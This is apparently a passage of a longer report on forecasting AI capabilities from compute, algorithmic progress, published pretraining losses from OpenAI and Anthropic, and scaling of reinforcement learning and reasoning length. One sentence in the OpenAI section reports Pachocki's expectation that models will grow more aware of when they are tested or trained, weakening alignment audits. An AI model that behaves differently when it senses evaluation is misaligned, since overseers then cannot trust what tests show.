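Better designs, data and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a leftward shift of the whole curve from compute to capability. A model trained with new methods then performs like an older one trained with more compute. Its "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A trend fitted to old models will underestimate the performance of new ones unless the forecaster uses effective compute.

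The size of the correction is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it from their ability scale with the formula

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. They measured k within three generations of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. By this estimate, better methods account for slightly more than half of the yearly rise in ability. But k was much lower for Llama 3.1 than for the two earlier generations, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and the plausible range runs from no gain at all to a factor of 50.

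Other estimates are no closer together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's estimate of a factor of 2 to 6 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of a different index. Its estimate is 60 using subjective weights on the levels, or 16 using the median level. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses regulating AI by limiting compute, gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60.

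The next table shows how this affects a forecast. It uses the earlier invented sigmoid, in which ten times more compute raises a score from 50% to 65%, and lists predicted scores for a model trained two years later with the amount of compute at which the old curve predicts 50%.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Gain over two years | Score where the old curve predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
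| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 4 times | 59% |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 36 times | 72% |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 256 times | 82% |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted | 3,600 times | 90% |

Even the lowest estimate produces an error larger than Owen's average error over a tenfold increase in compute. In practice the error is often smaller, because newer models also tend to be larger. When a curve is fitted to models from several years, some of the improvement from better methods is attributed to compute, which makes the curve too steep. If developers keep increasing compute at the usual pace, this extra steepness partly offsets the missing correction for better methods. The forecast goes wrong when compute and methods don't advance together, for example when a developer trains a small model with the latest methods, or when growth in compute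 slows.

The correction may also differ by scale and by task. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, and the rebalancing of parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. If that is right, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from growing compute budgets, and efficiency would improve more slowly if those budgets stopped growing. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in MATH Level 5, where the attainable score rose mainly among the models with the most compute. Attainable scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro hardly changed, so a correction averaged over many tests would be too small for mathematics and too large for MMLU-Pro.

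## Loss and capability figures released by OpenAI and Anthropic

Forecasters who compare published models usually have to estimate each model's loss from its size and data, because the companies building the strongest models seldom reveal it. OpenAI published the losses of its own models in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Outsiders can now compare leading models' measured losses with their scores.

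### OpenAI's losses

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models (models that have had only pretraining) from GPT-3.5 onward. The losses were measured on held-out code from OpenAI's internal codebase. The company used the same kind of code to forecast GPT-4's loss in 2023, and its researchers still rely most on such code to judge pretraining. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training text makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability.

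The table gives the figures from Pachocki's post. The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Ability Pachocki ties to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | making good use of step-by-step reasoning |
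| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | unknown |

Pachocki matched these abilities to the losses after seeing what the models could do, and stresses that nobody could have predicted the match beforehand. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a similar remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki forecasts further transformative abilities at losses from 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. This forecast is hard to prove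 wrong, since many different new abilities could count as transformative. Pachocki is more specific about safety testing, and expects today's main methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained.

The post lists four weaknesses of the measure. Companies test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture advances made outside pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code.

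Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he expects each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. The next table uses three invented values for the floor to show how much it matters. It applies Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, by which ten times the effective compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%.

| Floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
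|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.60 | 73 times | 42 times |

The exponent comes from ordinary text, not code, so the individual numbers mean little. But the spread between them is a problem for a forecaster, because reaching the middle of Pachocki's range could take a modest increase in effective compute or more than a tenfold one.

### Comparing companies

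Microsoft has published the only loss figure that outsiders can compare directly with OpenAI's, because the two companies use the same tokeniser and Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its model on the same code. The model, MAI-2 Base, got a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a statement quoted by thezvi.

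Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test text a special case, and suggested that companies with different tokenisers might report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.82 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while another company's model has a loss of 0.75 nats per token and its tokens average 3.5 bytes. The second model is slightly worse at predicting the text despite its lower loss per token, because its loss per byte is about 0.31 bits, compared with 0.30 for the first.

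Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenisers but not for differences in the test text. Anthropic measured its models on its own data, so a lower number from either company would not show that its model is better. Even a shared test can favour the company that trained on more text of the same kind. Researchers at Google DeepMind also note in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can predict a common mistake as confidently as a fact.

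### Equal loss, unequal scores

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later.

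To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic adapted the program Epoch AI uses for the public index and added hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few of these tests link the internal results to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. The table reproduces the figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

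| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, about a year and a half of progress at the usual pace of the public index. A forecast based only on the losses would have given the two models about the same score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning.

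Ranking these models by loss also puts them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of OpenAI's four but scores 12 points below o3. The rank correlation between loss and AECI across the four is about 0.2, lower than the 0.36 that Patel and colleagues found for models with mixed post-training. However, Kaplan chose these models to make a point, and four are too few for a reliable correlation.

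The same figures also suggest that loss may predict scores reasonably well among models with similar post-training, which is the use Kaplan defends. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so their post-training is more alike than either's is to o3's. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss falls by 0.028 and the AECI rises by 10 points, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. But two models can't establish a slope, and GPT-4.5 came out nine months later, so some of the 10-point gain may come from better post-training.

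Anthropic's three Sonnet models are a cleaner comparison in one respect, because a single company made them within about eight months. The last model scored 10 points higher than the first, a rate of about 15 points a year, even though their loss hardly changed.

### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

Soon after OpenAI released its figures, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, with Tom Cunningham). The paper plots the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

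In the slow phase, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the company released a few months apart, and then stayed almost level for nearly three years. That single drop is larger than the total decline of about 0.07 that a slope of 0.022 a year gives between late 2022 and February 2026. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pretraining than GPT-4, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

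The earlier slope is so close to zero that small changes in it have a large effect on the ratio. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The later slope also depends on a few models from a period of less than a year. The loss fairly clearly began to fall much faster, but the factor of seven is too imprecise to use in a forecast.

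A graph of loss against date also doesn't show how loss scales with compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as proof that pretraining is still improving, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used more compute in 2026, got more from the same compute, or released larger models. GPT-4.5, which was larger than other models of the time, reached a loss in early 2025 that OpenAI's main line didn't match until GPT-5.5, more than a year later. Part of the plateau therefore reflects which models OpenAI decided to sell.

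OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI staff gave a similar account. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some of their main ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

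### Could the graph be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data.

The part of the plateau before GPT-4o could be an artefact of a change of tokeniser. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for it. If the new tokens are 5% longer on this code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is equivalent to about 0.96 on the new scale, and GPT-4o improved on it by about 0.05, not by less than 0.01. The change would not explain why the loss stayed level from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, or why it then fell.

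A change in training data could explain the fall in loss on code. Adding more code to the pretraining text will lower loss on code by more than it improves the model in general. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous things that pretraining researchers still adjust. Losses on ordinary prose for the same models would show whether the improvement extends beyond code, but OpenAI has not published them.

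Microsoft's result makes it less likely that OpenAI's recent models did well mainly because code resembling the test had leaked into their training text. If that were the reason, an outside company should find it hard to match them, yet MAI-2 Base came close to GPT-5.6 Sol. However, one outside model cannot confirm the shape of the whole curve, and it doesn't rule out a general shift toward code at both companies.

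### No matching break in test scores

Capability scores did not also begin to rise faster in early 2026, at least on the public index, although they should have if lower loss makes models more capable. The table combines Epoch AI's dated scores for OpenAI's best models with GPT-6 Astra's 166 points in September 2026.

| Period | OpenAI's loss | Rise in ECI | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro (August to December 2025) | nearly level | 5.1 points | about 15 |
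| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro (December 2025 to April 2026) | beginning to fall | 6.6 points | about 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra (April to September 2026) | falling fast | about 4 points | about 11 |

The rates for the separate periods are uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro between 153 and 157 points and GPT-5.5 Pro between 159 and 165, so the rate for the middle period could be from about 5 to more than 30 points a year. Over the two later periods together, the index rose by about 11 points in nine months, the same pace as before. OpenAI's version of the index also shows no great change. According to iXBT, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's measure.

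GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 give a rough slope of 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. At that rate, the break, after which loss fell faster by 0.134 a year, should have added nearly 50 points a year. By September, seven months after the break, GPT-6 Astra should have been almost 30 points above the old trend, but it was on the trend. Noise could hide a jump that large only if the estimated slope were several times too steep.

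The ECI also sped up in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly level. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A forecaster relying on OpenAI's loss alone would have missed this change in the ECI and, when the loss sped up, would have predicted another that did not occur.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a tentative explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports. As Techkoll reports, they suggest that models differ both in loss and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Better use of tokens can raise test scores while loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models. The ECI lets models use output tokens flexibly,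 as does METR's own index, the MCI, which is described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Neither index shows a break in early 2026.

This explains the rise in scores from GPT-4o to o3 well. It explains 2026 less well, because gains from using tokens would have to slow just as gains from lower loss arrived, leaving the total about the same. That could happen if OpenAI moved effort from token use to lowering loss, but the unchanged total could also mean that the loss on code overstates general progress.

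Researchers could test METR's explanation by making OpenAI's models answer without writing out any reasoning first. If the explanation is right, scores on questions answered this way should have risen much faster after February 2026. Kaplan's post offers some indirect support. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts in it that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it out.

The scales themselves may also hide a break. The index's formula determines what one ECI point means, and equal steps in loss may not produce equal steps in points. Large gains on problems too hard for any existing test also add nothing to an index built from those tests. Ordinary benchmarks give poor coverage of solving open mathematics problems, for example, which is the ability that Pachocki ties most closely to the new losses.

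### Faster progress at Anthropic

In a later update to its analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's stayed fairly level.

Anthropic's capability scores, by contrast, did start rising faster. METR had access to the company's internal data for a report on how much AI is accelerating its research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7 times, and adding recent internal models raised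 it to about 1.9.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new line a slope of 29 AECI points a year, which implies a slope of about 15 before the break. A forecaster who extended the old line in October 2025 would have been about 14 points too low a year later, nearly two thirds of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

METR judged that AI's own contribution to research probably caused more than half of the speed-up. If so, faster growth in training compute and all other changes together explain less than half. Kaplan's post also suggests that compute played a minor part. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used far less.

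The figure of 10^26 FLOP is five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By Ho and colleagues' formula, five times the compute adds only about 7 ECI points, or roughly three months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Anthropic had expected to need more compute. In a March 2025 note on Willison's blog (2025), a writer says the company told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

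"Most" allows for exceptions, and these are likely to be the largest models, which also set the capability trend. Anthropic has not disclosed the compute used for its strongest model, which would be more useful to a forecaster than the compute used for a typical one. Still, several generations of strong models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would be hard to predict from any curve based on raw compute.

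What to expect next depends on what caused the speed-up. If AI is accelerating research, each better model should speed up work on the next one, and progress may keep accelerating. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025, with roughly straight trend lines before and after. Both doublings may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic started using later. In that case, progress would stay fast but not keep accelerating.

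The loss figures give this view mixed support. OpenAI's doubling came while its loss was nearly level, as one would expect if reinforcement learning caused it. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which reinforcement learning does not explain. Post-training also mattered for Anthropic's models before then. By February 2025, the Sonnet models had gained 10 points at almost constant loss, although their reinforcement learning may have been small by later standards.

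Part of the speed-up may have been a single jump. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a family larger than its Opus models. The company placed it 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, but the later Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 above. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. As METR had argued, a jump alone does not. Multiplying a starting rate of 15 points a year by 1.63 gives about 25 instead of 29, which would lower a one-year forecast by about 4 points.

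### What loss could have predicted

The evidence quite firmly supports one of Kaplan's claims, that loss cannot rank models with different post-training. GPT-4.5 and o3 would be enough to show this. Pachocki lists the same weakness, so the two disagree less about the facts than about how much this weakness matters.

Pachocki's stronger claim is that lower loss makes new kinds of ability possible, which post-training then brings out. The long plateau offers some evidence for this. For about the last 15 months of the plateau, OpenAI improved reasoning models built on base models with a loss near 0.90, raising the ECI to 155 points by December 2025. But the wave of mathematical results that Pachocki describes came only after the loss had dropped to about 0.76, which suggests that reinforcement learning alone was not enough to produce them.

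But OpenAI's reinforcement learning was also improving, and the model with a loss of 0.76 had the newest version. As thezvi argues, everything about these models improves over time, so a correlation between loss and mathematical ability does not show that one caused the other. OpenAI could separate the effects of loss and post-training by applying its latest post-training to an old base model with a loss of 0.90 and giving it the same open problems. If the old model failed, loss would be a useful sign of what post-training can achieve. No company has published such an experiment.

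For now, forecasters can predict when OpenAI will reach a given loss better than they can predict what the model will then be able to do. If the loss starts at 0.76 and falls by 0.156 a year, it will enter Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 after about five months and drop below it after about six. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, the same drop would take roughly three years. The loss could fall more slowly than the faster estimate assumes, because the curve must flatten as it nears its unknown floor, or more quickly if AI brings a burst of advances in pretraining methods, which Pachocki thinks could happen as early as 2027.

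Using loss as a limit on development, as Pachocki proposes, could make it a worse predictor. Kaplan expects that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning if the limit applied only to pretraining, and that they could game the measure. Lorica reports that Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Each of these would raise scores at a given loss, so a curve fitted before the limit would underpredict scores after it.

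## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A forecast based on pretraining loss alone leaves out gains from post-training, such as those between GPT-4o and o3. Adding the post-training compute to the forecast hardly helps. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, that much extra compute would cut the reducible loss by about 0.6%, too little to notice on any test.

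Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning follow their own smooth curves, but researchers have tested these curves over much narrower ranges than the curves for loss.

### How the methods work

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses problems with known answers, or programming problems with automatic tests. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 mathematics problems. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of +1 or −1. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards for their problem become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely. The updated model writes the next batch of solutions.

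The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 solutions get the same reward, because none is better than the average. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 solutions is right is 15%. At 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6%. Pretraining therefore has to produce a model that occasionally succeeds before this kind of training can help much.

A model can also use more computation when it answers, either by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first or by producing many answers from which a program picks one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, gives results for both methods on AIME, a mathematics competition. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1, which reasons at length, solved 74% with a single answer to each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program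 to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

### Forecasting a longer training run

OpenAI's post also included two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute in both, but OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the axes.

Khatri and colleagues ran controlled experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). They fitted this curve:

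score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid and B describe efficiency. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If a model starts at 25% with a ceiling of 65% and a B of 2, it scores 45% at C_mid, 57% at twice that compute and 63% at four times.

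In their largest test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the noisy start, and used it to forecast the score up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data gave an impossible ceiling of 100%. From three repeats of a smaller run, the researchers estimated an error margin of about 2 percentage points on a fitted ceiling.

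This forecast was easier than its distance suggests, because it covered only the flat top of the curve. By the fitted constants, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% after 100,000. A forecast made well before C_mid would be more useful but harder, because early scores contain little information about the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on how developers run the training. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. In another, letting the model reason for longer raised it from 61% to 64.5%, but the model needed more than four times the compute to reach half of its total gain. A developer who ran only a short trial would therefore have chosen shorter reasoning, which has the lower ceiling. Some training methods also become unstable, as one widely used method did after about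 6,000 GPU-hours, and the curve can't describe those runs.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to scores on problems held out of the training set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also looked at other kinds of test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Using results from the first 200 training steps, they fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They then continued training to step 350, which used nearly twice the compute.

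The line and the S-curve were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, much like the line and sigmoid in Finnveden's extrapolation. After that, the line was better for the model trained only on mathematics, while the S-curve was better for the other model's average score. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but less reliable for coding and planning.

Companies report similar trends at larger scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows that scores on training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps, and that performance on unseen tasks also improved smoothly. Microsoft AI (2026) reports the same kind of rise over thousands of steps for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Neither company says it predicted these curves in advance.

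### How pretraining affects the later gains

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, applied the same post-training to small base models whose losses differed. They pretrained the models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The study covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

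Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a lot. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues combined the two effects in one formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C/C_ref)

In the formula, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference value of C, f(L) is the score at C_ref, and g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in C beyond C_ref. A forecaster can estimate L from a scaling law and use it to predict a model's final score before the model is trained. The formula accurately predicted runs left out of the fit, but only when the researchers supplied the true loss, and those runs were no larger than the ones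 used in the fit.

They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. These results support Pachocki's claim that lower loss lets post-training achieve more, at least among small models trained with the same data and methods.

Longer pretraining may not always improve a model's performance after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse at that task than the 2.3-trillion-token copy, and about 2% worse on standard tests. It performed at the level of a copy pretrained on half as much text.

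Springer and colleagues attribute this to models' growing sensitivity to parameter changes. In smaller models they trained themselves, the same change to the parameters, even random noise, did more damage after longer pretraining. Eventually this damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text.

The two studies cover very different amounts of over-training. The copy of OLMo-1B that got worse had seen roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, while Shen and colleagues' language model had seen at most 200. Springer and colleagues found no decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, only about 430 per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, so developers do train models between these levels. Springer and colleagues also left reinforcement learning for later work, so it is unknown whether the effect would lower a reasoning model's scores.

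### How much compute further gains cost

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord uses OpenAI's graphs to estimate how much compute these gains require. He reads the graphs as showing that o1's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions, but only from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI graph fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute that ended with o3.

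Ord then compares both with pretraining, where each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. According to two earlier estimates, using 100 times more compute for training improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more for answering. Matching one GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone would therefore take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. This figure is much less well supported than the AIME comparison, because it combines slopes read off a few graphs with estimates made in other settings, including board games.

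Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they started with so little of it. Increasing it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. In late 2025, Ord expected that reinforcement learning could grow by another 10 to 100 times before further increases required much more total compute, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into higher scores. Users pay for longer reasoning every time they run the model.

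Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. It notes that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as a common older one. OpenAI may also have had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was such a small part of the total.

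Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Ord's ratios are therefore best read as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models. OpenAI's scores have kept rising, but its pretraining loss fell too, so the rise doesn't show whether the ratios still hold.

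### Many attempts at one problem

Repeated sampling is the easiest use of answering compute to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to an invented test in which a third of the problems have a success rate of 10% per attempt, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%.

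| Attempts | 10% problems | 1% problems | 0.1% problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each kind of problem goes from mostly unsolved to almost always solved within about a hundredfold increase in attempts. The average across all problems rises more slowly because harder problems take more attempts before they start being solved. In this test, even the hardest problems have a 0.1% chance of being solved on each attempt, so almost none remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

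On real tests, the average often follows a power law instead:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a k^(−b)

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that this happens only when the test has enough very hard problems, in the right proportions. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. They checked the explanation with Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law.

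A forecaster can therefore estimate how success rates vary across problems and use that to calculate the curve for many attempts. On artificial data, this method's error in estimating the exponent b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the averages. The forecaster can count the problems the model never solved in the sample, but has to assume a shape for the distribution of success rates to estimate how hard those problems are.

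These formulas count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but in practice the right attempt still has to be identified. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when a program chose which answers to submit, but would have averaged 156 with random choices. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, because the contest's tests identified the correct answers.

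*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes reliable, since base models often match their trained versions when both get many attempts. On this view, a base model's success rate over many attempts is a rough guide to what training could make it do consistently.

Cheng and colleagues' results fit this view only partly. Reinforcement learning usually raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt and lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, both shares rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. A forecast of a reasoning model's score therefore needs to specify the number of attempts.

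### Longer reasoning can lower scores

Longer reasoning can lower a model's accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high as models reasoned for longer, but fell on some new tasks built to look for such declines. Tasks on which larger models do worse showed little decline with longer reasoning, so a forecaster can't use one kind of decline to predict the other.

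Whether longer reasoning helps can also depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose score collapsed when it reasoned for longer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the results were erratic and longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning and penalised excess length, the score peaked at 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

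During training, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by reasoning for longer again. A curve of score against reasoning length therefore describes one version of a model and may not fit the next.

### Which tasks should improve most

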